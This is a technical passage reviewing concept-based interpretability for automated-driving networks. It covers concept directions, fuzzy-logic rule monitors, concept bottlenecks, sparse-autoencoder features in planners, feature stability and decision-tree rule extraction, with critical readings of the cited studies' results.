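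To find out whether a pedestrian detector relies on zebra crossings, an engineer could label crossings, train a direction for them and compute this share. The result covers many images at once. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of more than thirty methods, Schwalbe (2022) considers this an advantage over heatmaps. However, $S_c(x)$ is a gradient, so, like a gradient heatmap, it can be zero once the pedestrian score has levelled off.

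### Do near and distant arms share a direction?

A pedestrian detector that represented arms well only at one distance would have a dangerous gap. Schwalbe looked for such a gap in the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16 and the object detector Mask R-CNN. The test images came from MS COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with hand-labeled body points such as wrists and ankles. COCO doesn't give distances, so Schwalbe estimated each person's height in pixels from the labeled points and standard body proportions, then used that height to sort people into far, middle and close groups.

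In the first test, Schwalbe trained a direction for each body part on people of all sizes and measured how well it worked for each size. The differences were no larger than expected, given that errors on small objects lower the overlap score more. In the second test, Schwalbe trained separate directions for each size. These were not clearly better than the general direction and sometimes did worse, which suggests that the networks share at least part of their representation across sizes.

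Schwalbe also compared the directions $a$ and $b$ themselves, using their cosine similarity

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the best layers, the directions for single sizes had a similarity above 0.7 with the general one, and the direction for distant people deviated most. The same measure gave sensible relations between body parts: hands were closer to arms and feet to legs, while eyes differed most from the rest.

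Schwalbe concludes that the representations are mostly independent of size. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the directions are only partly aligned. The test also left out people shorter than a fifth of the image, who are probably the hardest to detect. Even with a single direction for all arms, a detector may miss distant people more often, because detection also depends on how later layers use the information.

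### Checking a rule at every pixel

Once a network has an arm output, engineers can write rules that connect it to the ordinary outputs. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, tested the rule that body parts belong to people. For two body parts, it reads

$$\text{arm}(p)\lor\text{eye}(p)\;\rightarrow\;\text{person}(p).$$

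The concept models supply the left side of the rule. For the right side, each pixel inside a box that the detector labelled "person" receives that box's confidence. A pixel that probably shows an arm but lies outside every person box breaks the rule, which may mean that the detector missed someone.

Ordinary logic would first have to turn each score into true or false. Fuzzy logic allows any truth value between 0 and 1. In the version named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz,

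$$a\lor b=\min(1,\,a+b),\qquad a\rightarrow b=\min(1,\,1-a+b).$$

Suppose the arm score at one pixel is 0.8, the eye score 0 and the person score 0.3. The left side of the rule is $\min(1,\,0.8+0)=0.8$, and the whole rule has truth value $\min(1,\,1-0.8+0.3)=0.5$. The alarm value is one minus the truth value, so it is also 0.5 and just reaches the default threshold. With an arm score of 0.55 and a person score of 0.45, the truth value would be 0.9. Under ordinary logic with a cut at 0.5, both cases would break the rule, although the second may reflect only uncertainty.

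Schwalbe and colleagues attached models for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to Mask R-CNN and to a smaller detector, EfficientDet D1. Both detectors were trained on COCO, and the test used COCO's validation images. The masks were rough, with overlap scores for Mask R-CNN ranging from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes, even with tuned thresholds. To determine whether a whole image was suspicious, the monitor used the highest average alarm value in any window of 33 by 33 pixels.

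One measure of such a monitor is how often it gives a randomly chosen faulty image a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen faultless one. Guessing achieves 50%. The monitor achieved about 63% for Mask R-CNN and up to 70% for EfficientDet. For single pixels, the figures were 83% and 85%, respectively.

At one threshold for EfficientDet, the monitor flagged at least 98% of faulty images (recall), and at least 60% of its alarms were correct (precision). However, EfficientDet probably made errors in more than half of the images, so flagging every image would have been almost as precise. This estimate comes from the paper's best scores on a measure that strongly favours recall, which are 0.975 for Mask R-CNN and 0.993 for EfficientDet. A monitor that flagged every image would earn these scores if 27.7% and about 58% of the images were faulty, and the paper gives 27.7% as the share of faulty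 images. A stricter threshold, with at least 95% precision and about 10% recall, looks more useful. The monitor would then miss most errors, but nearly all its alarms would be correct.

Fuzzy logic helped mainly when nobody had tuned the threshold. At the default of 0.5, it raised EfficientDet's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.42 to 0.56. With the best threshold for each logic, the scores were 0.749 and 0.752.

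The rule also helped find errors worth examining. In the images with the lowest truth values, Schwalbe and colleagues saw that Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when an obstacle divided a person into separate parts, and that it seemed to confuse people with animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. An engineer can turn each finding into new training images and test cases.

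The average truth value over a test set is less informative because most pixels show no body part, and the rule is automatically true for those pixels. The average was about 0.99 for Mask R-CNN and 0.98 for EfficientDet.

### Learning the rule from the network

Experts wrote the rule about body parts, but in 2020 Johannes Rabold, Gesina Schwalbe and Ute Schmid showed how to derive rules from a network's behaviour. Their method combines concept analysis with inductive logic programming, a family of algorithms that search for logical rules that cover positive examples and exclude negative ones.

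The concept models first locate parts such as eyes, noses and mouths in each image. A program turns their positions into logical facts, for instance that one part is above another. The network's own output then determines whether the image counts as a positive or a negative example, so the rule imitates the network and not the true labels. For a network that recognises faces, the result might look like this (an illustration):

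$$\text{face}(X)\leftarrow \text{eye}(A,X)\wedge\text{nose}(B,X)\wedge\text{mouth}(C,X)\wedge\text{above}(A,B)\wedge\text{above}(B,C).$$

Image $X$ is a face if it contains an eye above a nose above a mouth. A heatmap could highlight all three parts, but it couldn't show that their order matters. If the learned rule lacks the two "above" conditions, an engineer has reason to test the network on faces with misplaced parts.

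The rule is a surrogate for the network. Schwalbe (2022) reports that it reached high fidelity in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study. However, the experiments used generated pictures of faces, where a few parts in fixed relations determine the answer. Street scenes contain far more objects and relations. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) consider the fidelity of concept-based surrogates too limited for comparing networks quantitatively in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*.

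A learned rule is also limited to the concepts and relations that people supplied. If a network recognises faces by skin texture, and nobody has trained a model for skin texture, the algorithm will return the best rule it can build from eyes, noses and mouths. On ordinary faces, that rule may still match the network's output almost every time.

### Searching for images that break a rule

A rule may hold on every recorded image and fail after a tiny change to one of them. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, search for such changes. For the rule

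$$\varphi:\ \text{red}\wedge\text{octagonal}\rightarrow\text{stop sign},$$

they look for the smallest change $\epsilon$ to an image $x$ for which $\varphi(x+\epsilon)$ is false. An ordinary adversarial attack succeeds as soon as the network no longer outputs "stop sign". This attack also requires the concept models to keep detecting red and an octagon. The rule's fuzzy truth value has a gradient almost everywhere, so existing attack algorithms can lower it step by step.

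Dankworth and colleagues then retrained networks on the altered images. One of their datasets contains German traffic signs. They made a biased version by pasting a small coloured rectangle specific to each type of sign into the images, so that a network could learn to recognise the rectangle instead of the sign. The table shows average F1 scores on the original data for networks that had learned from the biased version.

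| Network | Before retraining | After ordinary attack | After rule attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Both kinds of retraining removed most of the damage, and retraining on rule attacks scored at most two percentage points higher than retraining on ordinary attacks. For ResNet-8, that lead could be chance, because repeated runs had a standard deviation of four to five points. Retraining on rule attacks also gave less protection against ordinary attacks. On unbiased signs altered by an ordinary attack, the vision transformer scored 0.689 after retraining on rule attacks and 0.866 after retraining on ordinary attacks.

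A successful attack may exploit an error in the concept model rather than in the sign recogniser. For example, the concept model may still output "red" for a sign that the attack has turned grey. An engineer should therefore check that the sign is still red and octagonal before counting the altered image as a failure of the sign recogniser.

Dankworth and colleagues also warn that complying with a rule does not prove that the network uses it. If a network never represents red or octagons, the rule's condition is never met, so the rule always holds. A network that recognises signs only by the pasted rectangles could therefore comply perfectly.

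### Routing decisions through concepts

Concept bottleneck models are designed to rule out unused concepts. The network first computes a score for each concept and then derives its output from these scores. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, added a concept layer of this kind to a finished planner and tested the resulting network, CW-Net, in a real car.

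The planner, an experimental one from the developer Motional, receives a list of nearby objects and considers 146 possible paths. It represents each path in its scene as a vector $z_i$, and a final layer $R$ turns this vector into a reward, which is higher the more the path resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest reward. CW-Net replaces the last step:

$$r_i=R(z_i)\quad\text{becomes}\quad r'_i=R'(C(z_i)).$$

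The classifier $C$ computes one number for each concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and a new layer $R'$ computes the reward from these numbers alone. Kenny and colleagues trained $C$ on labelled scenes, trained $R'$ to choose the same paths as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

In simulation, CW-Net drove as well as the original planner, with differences of less than 1% on all measures. But it detected concepts poorly. Recall averaged 77% and precision only 23%, so most reports of a concept were wrong, and the F1 score for "close to cyclist" was zero. The new layer still chose the original path in about 94% of cases, probably because $R'$ receives a graded number for each concept instead of a yes or no, and these numbers can carry information that their labels don't describe. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally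 faithful because every decision passes through the concept layer. The decisions do depend on that layer's numbers, but the numbers may not represent the concepts they are named after.

During a test on closed grounds, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped at the same place with almost the same concept scores. This rules out the cone as the cause, but it doesn't fully establish that the "approaching stopped vehicle" concept made the car stop, because nobody changed the concept's score to see whether the car would then drive on.

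In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist while the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became cautious and began to engage the system at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner lacked suitable input data for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one, but a separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car each time. The concept display helped expose this fault, because the planner would have seemed to handle cyclists well from the car's behavior alone.

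In a third case, the car stopped near parked cars while the display showed "close to another vehicle", and it drove on once the driver had moved it further away from them. That test used a variant in which the original planner drives and the concept classifier runs alongside it, so the displayed concept couldn't have influenced the decision.

Kenny and colleagues showed videos of these events to 120 people online and asked how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw the concept explanations averaged 3.4, and those who did not averaged 5.5. The main results leave out a fourth event, in which the car braked while "approaching stopped vehicle" was active, but the true cause was a fault in the component that generates the possible paths. The concept explanation significantly shifted people's opinions in that case too, so it can persuade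 people even when it names the wrong cause.

In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) use 643 short scene descriptions, such as "a photo of a car driving on a highway", instead of labelling images for every concept. They wrote the descriptions with the help of a language model and existing annotations. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, scores how well each description fits a video frame. A second network uses the scores from a sequence of frames to predict the steering angle and the distance to the car ahead.

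The table compares the average errors with those of networks that use ordinary image features. GapFormer is an earlier model with a different second network, and the rest differ only in their image features.

| Image features | Steering, Comma | Distance, Comma | Steering, nuScenes | Distance, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| ResNet | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
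| CLIP | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| Vision transformer | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| ResNet with GapFormer | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

On the Comma recordings, the concept model predicted steering much less accurately than the three comparable networks, but predicted distance more accurately. GapFormer beat the concept model in every column of the results table. These results are too erratic to show how much accuracy the bottleneck loses. Using 48 descriptions drawn at random from the 643 reduced the distance error on nuScenes from 4.21 to 0.02. The nuScenes experiments used only 250 scenes, about 25 of them for testing.

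The second network also receives the car's earlier speeds, steering angles and distances to the car ahead, so its output doesn't depend only on the concepts. Since distances change slowly, it could predict the next distance fairly well without any description of the scene. The descriptions were also often inaccurate. Three people checked the top three descriptions for each of 50 short videos per dataset, and all three were correct in only 23% of individual ratings for nuScenes and 19% for Comma.

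### A second classifier that checks the first

A bottleneck can also sit in a separate network, which leaves the main detector unchanged. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, crop each detected object and pass it to a small classifier. This classifier checks for ten parts: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars. It then classifies the object from these parts. If the detector labels an object as a person and the classifier does not, the monitor raises an alarm.

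An ordinary bottleneck classifier became much less accurate when image quality changed. In simulated fog, its accuracy on people fell from 89.3% to 34.6%. Keser and colleagues therefore filtered the images first, keeping edges and removing most information about colour and lighting. With the filter, the classifier scored 87.4% on clear images and 84.7% in fog, so it was much more robust but about two percentage points less accurate on clear images.

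When it was first used to monitor the detector SqueezeDet on KITTI, a driving dataset from Germany, it caught only 7% of false car detections and 1% of false pedestrian detections. After Keser and colleagues trained it further on SqueezeDet's errors, recall rose to 56% for cars and 95% for pedestrians, with precision of 81% and 72%. This extra training makes the monitor less independent, since it now depends on how one detector fails. The training may also have changed what the ten part scores respond to.

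On COCO, the monitor caught only 4% of the people that the detector had apparently hallucinated. Keser and colleagues looked at more than 50 of the cases the monitor missed and found that most were labelling errors, often a real person whom nobody had marked. The monitor's true recall is therefore probably higher.

Such a monitor runs only when the detector reports something. Keser (2023) notes in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* that it can therefore find false detections but not missed objects. The rule that an arm implies a person can help find missed people, because an arm outside every person box can indicate someone the detector missed. The two checks also provide different information. An alarm from the separate classifier casts doubt on a detection, but the classifier's part scores don't show anything about how the detector works.

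### When a concept score misleads

A linear model can often find information in a layer that doesn't affect the network's output. For example, a layer might contain the colour of a pedestrian's coat even though the pedestrian score doesn't depend on it. Finding a clear "arm" direction therefore doesn't show that the detector recognises people by their arms. TCAV's derivative gives some evidence about this, but moving activations along a direction can create combinations that no real image would produce. It is safer to also cover the arms in the images and check whether the pedestrian score falls.

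The direction depends on the training examples. If an engineer trains "arm" on whole images, half showing people with visible arms and half showing empty streets, any trace of a person separates the two groups, so the resulting direction may represent "person" instead. The rule that an arm implies a person would then fail as a check, because when the network overlooked somebody, the arm score would probably be low too and the monitor would not raise an alarm. Net2Vec's masks reduce this risk because they make the rest of the body count as "not arm". Adding images of people with hidden arms as "not arm" examples would also help.

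Suitable example images are scarce, so Mikriukov and colleagues made their own by pasting cut-out heads, torsos and legs onto random noise. They found similar concepts at similar relative depths in three different object detectors, which suggests where an engineer might start looking in a new one. But a direction learned from body parts on noise may differ from one learned from street scenes. An engineer can check this by training the direction on several different sets of images and comparing the results by cosine similarity. Retraining the network changes its activations, so the engineer then needs to retrain the concept models as well. Without these steps, a concept result would be weak evidence in a safety case.

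The labels also limit which concepts can be found. A detector may rely on zebra crossings, but an engineer who has labelled only body parts will find arms, legs and eyes in its activations, not crossings. Methods such as sparse autoencoders can be used to search for concepts without labels, but people must then work out what each concept means.

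## Discovering concepts with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. Training needs no labels, and people try to name the features afterward. Most research on the method concerns language models, but researchers have recently applied it to trajectory predictors and end-to-end planners.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

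The simplest way to search for concepts without labels is to look at the scenes in which each neuron in a layer is most active. This often fails because one neuron, like the filters that Fong and Vedaldi studied, can help represent several concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than a layer has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. The directions then overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few concepts occur at the same time.

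Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts. A car ahead moves the activations in the direction (1, 0), a red light in the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and a pedestrian in the direction (−0.5, −0.87). A red light and a pedestrian lower the first neuron's activation by the same amount, so that neuron alone can't distinguish them. We can distinguish them by taking the dot product of the activations with each concept's direction. For example, a red light of strength 2 gives the activations (−1, 1.73), whose dot products with the car, red light and pedestrian directions are about −1, 2 and −1, so only the red light's is positive.

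### Learning the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has to find such directions from the activations alone. For a vector $x$ of activations, its encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, sets negative strengths to zero and keeps only the $k$ largest. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from what is left:

$$z=\text{TopK}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)\bigr),\qquad \hat x=Dz.$$

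The vector $z$ holds the feature strengths, and each column of the dictionary $D$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $D$ to minimise the reconstruction loss $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2$, averaged over many scenes, while the driving network stays unchanged. In the example with $k=1$, the encoder keeps only the red-light feature, with strength 2, and multiplying its direction by 2 gives the reconstruction (−1, 1.73).

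The limit on $k$, which allows only a few features per scene, is the main reason the loss favours directions for things that appear and disappear independently of each other. Without it, the decoder could rebuild the activations from almost any set of directions. The loss doesn't measure meaning, so it can't guarantee that a person will recognise a feature.

### Naming the features

In *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary for a small version of Wayformer, which predicts several possible paths for one road user. The dictionary had 49,152 features, four times the number of activations in the layer, with $k=128$. Only 26,999 were ever active. Feeding the reconstruction back into Wayformer moved the predicted path by 26 cm on average, compared with Wayformer's usual error of 135 cm.

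The researchers tried to name each feature by looking for what the scenes that activated it most had in common. For feature 6958, all of these scenes showed left turns. They thought feature 21952 might represent dense traffic with pedestrians on the pavement. Feature 23899 seemed to respond to one particular recording, which suggests that the dictionary or the predictor had memorised it. Some features had no recognisable theme. At one minute per feature, an engineer would need 450 hours to look through all the active ones, although grouping features that are active together shortens the work.

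Researchers can test a feature's name by changing the feature's strength and running the rest of the network. When Motzkus and colleagues increased feature 6958, the predictions for random scenes shifted towards a left turn, much more than for the other features they tried, so the name fits what the feature does. But the shift occurred whatever the scene looked like, so the feature resembles a decision to turn left more than a reason for turning. An engineer who wants to judge the network's reasons needs features that represent those reasons.

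### Tracing a planner's scores

In *Driving the Wrong Way* (July 2026), Franz Motzkus and Sebastian Bernhard applied the method to two end-to-end planners. One, GTRS, evaluates a large set of candidate paths. Separate output heads predict how well each path would do on collisions, lane keeping, traffic lights, progress and other criteria, and the planner picks the path with the best combined score. Motzkus and Bernhard inserted the dictionary directly before these heads, so every score depended on the reconstructed activations.

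They chose a dictionary with 256 features and $k=64$ because larger dictionaries tended to spread information about the car's own speed and acceleration over more features and, they feared, would memorise scenes. However, a quarter of the features are still active for every path, so explaining one score can involve 64 features.

To connect features to heads, they first estimated the influence of feature $i$ on the output $f_h$ of head $h$ with a gradient,

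$$\alpha_{h,i}=\frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i-\bar z_i),$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the feature's average strength. For the most promising features, they then set the strength to its average and measured how much the output really changed:

$$I_{h,i}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|f_h(z)-f_h(z^{\,i\leftarrow\bar z_i})|\,\bigr].$$

This second step is an intervention, so it avoids the weaknesses of gradients. The first step still has those weaknesses and can discard an important feature whose effect on a head has levelled off.

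One group of features was active when there was a vehicle ahead. As expected, these features affected the collision heads, and their influence was greater for candidate paths that would hit the vehicle. But they also affected all the other heads. Feature 58, for example, influenced the traffic-light score. According to Motzkus and Bernhard, this is because a car close in front often means a junction or a queue at a light in the training data, so the planner learned to treat the car as a clue.

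This clue could fail at a red light on an empty road, for example, but how much that matters is less clear. The analysis used only the ten scenes that activated each feature most, and it measured changes in a score, not in the chosen path. The dependence may also be partly reasonable, since a car stuck behind a stopped vehicle can't run the light.

The other planner, iPAD, apparently made no use of what was behind the car. Removing the rear camera's image didn't change the features, and there was no measurable gradient between that camera and the output. An engineer could have found this without a dictionary by blanking the camera and comparing the paths, but would have had to think of trying it.

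### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to improve GTRS by setting three features to zero in every scene. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. The table gives the results on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Higher is better in every row.

| Score | Dictionary inserted | Three features off |
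|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner, without a dictionary, scored 0.524 overall, 0.069 lower than the edited version. The edited planner drove more cautiously but made somewhat less progress.

This gain is weak evidence that the edit repaired a fault. Motzkus and Bernhard report the scores for NAVSIM's evaluation data, but they do not mention a separate set of scenes for choosing the three features. If they chose and scored the features on the same scenes, the reported gain is probably too large. They also don't compare it with the effect of switching off three other features. That control matters because replacing the activations with an imperfect copy can apparently raise the score by itself. One of their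 larger dictionaries reached 0.552 with nothing switched off, a gain almost half as large as that from the targeted edit.

The benchmark also favours caution. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how NAVSIM tests a four-second plan while the other road users follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car. If the edited planner slows down for no reason, no driver behind it brakes or overtakes in response. A loss of 0.10 in progress might therefore matter more in real traffic than it does in the overall score.

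Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their influence and didn't say what any of them represents. An engineer would know that the planner scored better without them, but not which learned error about traffic had been removed, or where removing it might do harm.

### Do the features depend on the camera?

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, October 2026) uses a simpler planner built for the study. The planner receives one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and the route intent (straight, left or right). From these it computes a vector of 384 numbers, proposes 50 paths and selects the one with the lowest predicted error. The dictionary for this vector also has 384 features, with $k=24$. If the planner represents more than 384 concepts in superposition, a dictionary of this size can't give each its own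 feature.

Gagvani and colleagues grouped features that were often active in the same scenes. This produced four clusters, each typical of one kind of driving: left turns, right turns, slow driving straight ahead or fast driving straight ahead. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy, although they had not used the intent to form the clusters.

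This result is not very impressive, because the planner receives the route intent as an input. It confirms that the information is still present at the last layer and that the dictionary preserves it. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These figures imply that about 80% to 90% of the scenes involved straight driving, so always guessing "straight" would also have scored well.

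A more useful experiment measured how much the features depended on what the camera saw. Gagvani and colleagues combined each of 9,000 images with all three route intents and two past motions, standing still and driving steadily at about 6 m/s. They then divided the variance of the features among the inputs:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
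| Intent and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

The image alone explained 14.3% of the variance, and about a third of the variance involved the image in some way. These shares depend on the chosen inputs, since a wider range of speeds would have increased the share of past motion. Even so, the features mostly represented where the car was heading and how fast it had been going, rather than things on the road.

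Some features did respond to changes in the road scene. Gagvani and colleagues used an image editor to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. They then strengthened those features one at a time in unedited scenes. If a red light strengthens a feature and makes the car brake, strengthening that feature directly should also increase braking.

The direction was as expected in only 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was $r=0.172$, so the response explains about 3% of the variation in the effect. A feature that becomes active at red lights may therefore have little to do with stopping for them. Names based on ordinary scenes have a similar problem. Whether a feature tended to be active during braking correctly predicted the direction of its effect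 on braking for 56.7% of features.

Individual features can be much more reliable than this average. Strengthening feature 137 increased braking in every scene tested, and strengthening it more almost always increased braking further. But it was the best of 340 active features for this purpose, so its results are little evidence of how reliable the others are. All of these tests were open-loop, meaning the planner proposed a path for a recorded moment but no car drove it, so the planner never had to plan from the situation its path would have led to.

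### Features in driving world models

A driving world model predicts both how a scene will develop and what the car should do. In November 2026, Tao and colleagues trained dictionaries on three layers of each of three such models. They suspected that a visual concept such as a car may need several directions, so their own method groups four directions into a block that counts as one feature. It also lets a block contribute to neighbouring image positions, because roads and vehicles span many of them.

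To test whether features matched real objects, Tao and colleagues used programs to label roads, vehicles and traffic lights in 300 images. For each kind of object, they chose the best feature on one set of drives, then measured how well it marked the right area on other drives. The blocks from their smaller training set had F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars and 0.05 for traffic lights. In general, no single feature located traffic lights, although the paper's opening figure shows one that picks them out. One reason may be that a light covers very little of the coarse grid on which these models represent an image. The traffic light score is the least certain because only ten of the test images contained a labelled light.

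Better reconstruction didn't always bring more meaningful features. One common variant of the sparse autoencoder reconstructed slightly less of the variance in the activations than the standard version (0.668 against 0.680) but scored higher on the combined test of objects, relations and states (0.567 against 0.540). An engineer therefore can't choose a dictionary by reconstruction loss alone.

Tao and colleagues then searched for changes to one or two blocks that would prevent a collision in 16 cases where two of the models had planned a path that would hit another vehicle. They repeated each successful change twice with new random noise. In 11 cases the edited plan avoided an at-fault collision in all three runs, and in six it also passed every check on lane, comfort and progress. All 16 scenes came from the data used to train the dictionaries, and the search was tailored to each case,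 so these results don't show how well the edits would work elsewhere.

In one case, the planned path hit a box truck. Changing a block associated with cars slowed the approach and avoided the truck, while three random changes within the same block did not. Tao and colleagues suggest that information about vehicles had too little influence on the original plan. However, a strong general push towards braking would explain the result equally well. They had chosen the direction of the change on another scene because it slowed the car, the change was ten times the size of the original activations, and it also worked when they applied it away from the truck.

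### Would a second dictionary contain the same features?

Before reporting that a planner uses feature 58, an engineer would do well to check whether the feature reflects the planner or only one training run of the dictionary. Researchers have studied this question on language models by training several dictionaries on the same activations with different random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared between runs for one large dictionary.

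Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. For the direction $e_i$ of each feature in one dictionary, they computed the share of the $N=95$ others that contained a similar direction:

$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Bigl\{\max_j\cos\bigl(e_i,e^{(n)}_j\bigr)\ge 0.7\Bigr\}.$$

The average was about 0.75. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Stability also depends heavily on $k$. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compared three runs on a small language model and found that 64% of features were stable at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and only 3% at $k=256$.

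The unstable features are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they occupy nearly the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divides the region differently. Removing unstable features affected the language model much less than removing stable ones. In GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard found several features for a car ahead that differed in the vehicle's distance, type and colour. A second dictionary might divide such cars differently and still show that cars ahead affect the traffic-light score. It would then be safer to report the group of car-ahead features than feature 58 alone.

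It is unknown whether this holds for driving networks. Gagvani and colleagues and Tao and colleagues each trained their driving dictionaries with a single random seed, and neither of the studies Motzkus led compares several runs. Repeating the training is practical for a layer of a few hundred numbers. For larger dictionaries, Lim and colleagues can predict fairly well from a single run which features are stable, mainly because stable features tend to have close neighbours in the dictionary. However, they too have tested this only on language models.

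Stable features could still reflect the data more than the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries with random, partly frozen directions score close to fully trained ones on several standard measures. In a related control, Gagvani and colleagues trained a small add-on that used the dictionary's features to correct the planner's choice of path, which reduced the path error by 3.44%. The reduction was slightly smaller with the raw activations (2.74%) and with an encoder that started from random values and learned only this task (2.86%).

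### From an unexpected feature to a road test

Even a good reconstruction can omit something that matters. The dictionary for GTRS preserved 99.5% of the variance in the activations, yet replacing the activations with its reconstruction lowered the overall driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. The missing 0.5% evidently affected which paths the planner chose. A dictionary could omit a rare hazard in the same way, because rare cases add almost nothing to the average loss. Tao and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their interventions by adding the change to the original activations instead of replacing them. But an engineer who reviews the named features still can't see what the dictionary left out, so finding nothing suspicious among them is not evidence that the planner is free of undesirable behaviour.

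A suspicious entry is more useful, because it can suggest a test that doesn't depend on the dictionary. A requirement for traffic lights would normally cover the light, the stop line and the car's speed, but not the vehicle ahead. After seeing feature 58, an engineer could collect scenes with a red light and a car in front, erase that car, and check whether the planner now gives a better traffic-light score to paths that cross the stop line. As a control, the engineer could instead erase a parked car of similar size.

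If the score rises only when the car ahead disappears, the fault is real, even if the feature was mislabeled or another dictionary wouldn't contain it. If nothing changes, feature 58 may still matter in other scenes, but the engineer has no fault to report yet. NAVSIM's average traffic-light score of 0.999 isn't enough to determine whether the fault exists, because it doesn't show how many scenes had a red light and no car in front.

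## Extracting if-then rules and decision trees from driving policies

A policy is a function that chooses an action, such as braking or changing lanes, for every situation. Sparse autoencoder features can show what a policy reacts to, but they don't form a description that someone could run in its place. Rule extraction produces such a description, but rules that reproduce the network's behavior accurately are often too long to read.

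### A braking policy and its tree

Suppose a network decides whether to brake for the car ahead. It receives the gap $d$, from 0 to 60 m, and the closing speed $v$, from 0 to 20 m/s. It has learned to brake whenever the gap would close in less than three seconds, or $d<3v$ (all numbers in this example are invented). To find this rule, an engineer who doesn't know it runs the network on many evenly spread combinations of $d$ and $v$ and trains a decision tree on the outputs.

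A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which gives the action. One of the best trees with four leaves is:

- If $v\le 10$ m/s, brake when $d\le 15$ m.
- If $v>10$ m/s, brake when $d\le 45$ m.

This tree has a fidelity of 87.5%. At a closing speed of 2 m/s and a gap of 12 m, the tree brakes when the network doesn't, which is only a nuisance. At 9 m/s and 20 m, the tree doesn't brake when the network does, even though the cars would collide in 2.2 seconds at that speed.

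More leaves help, but slowly. The network's boundary is a sloping line, and the tree can only approximate it with a staircase. With $L$ leaves and evenly spaced steps, the tree can reach

$$\text{fidelity}=1-\frac{1}{2L},$$

so 99% takes 50 leaves and 99.9% takes 500. Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, a master's thesis from the Technical University of Darmstadt, gives the same reason why trees can copy networks badly. A single neuron can compute whether one input is larger than another, while a tree may, in the worst case, need a separate threshold for every training example.

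Choosing better inputs can remove the problem. If the engineer also gives the tree the time to collision, $d/v$, a single threshold at three seconds reproduces the network exactly.

Fidelity also depends on which recorded moments the engineer uses to measure it. Suppose that in nine out of ten moments the gap is wide and the closing speed low, so neither the network nor the tree brakes, and the remaining moments are spread evenly as before. The four-leaf tree then has a fidelity of 98.75%, although it makes the same dangerous mistakes.

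### Reading rules off the layers

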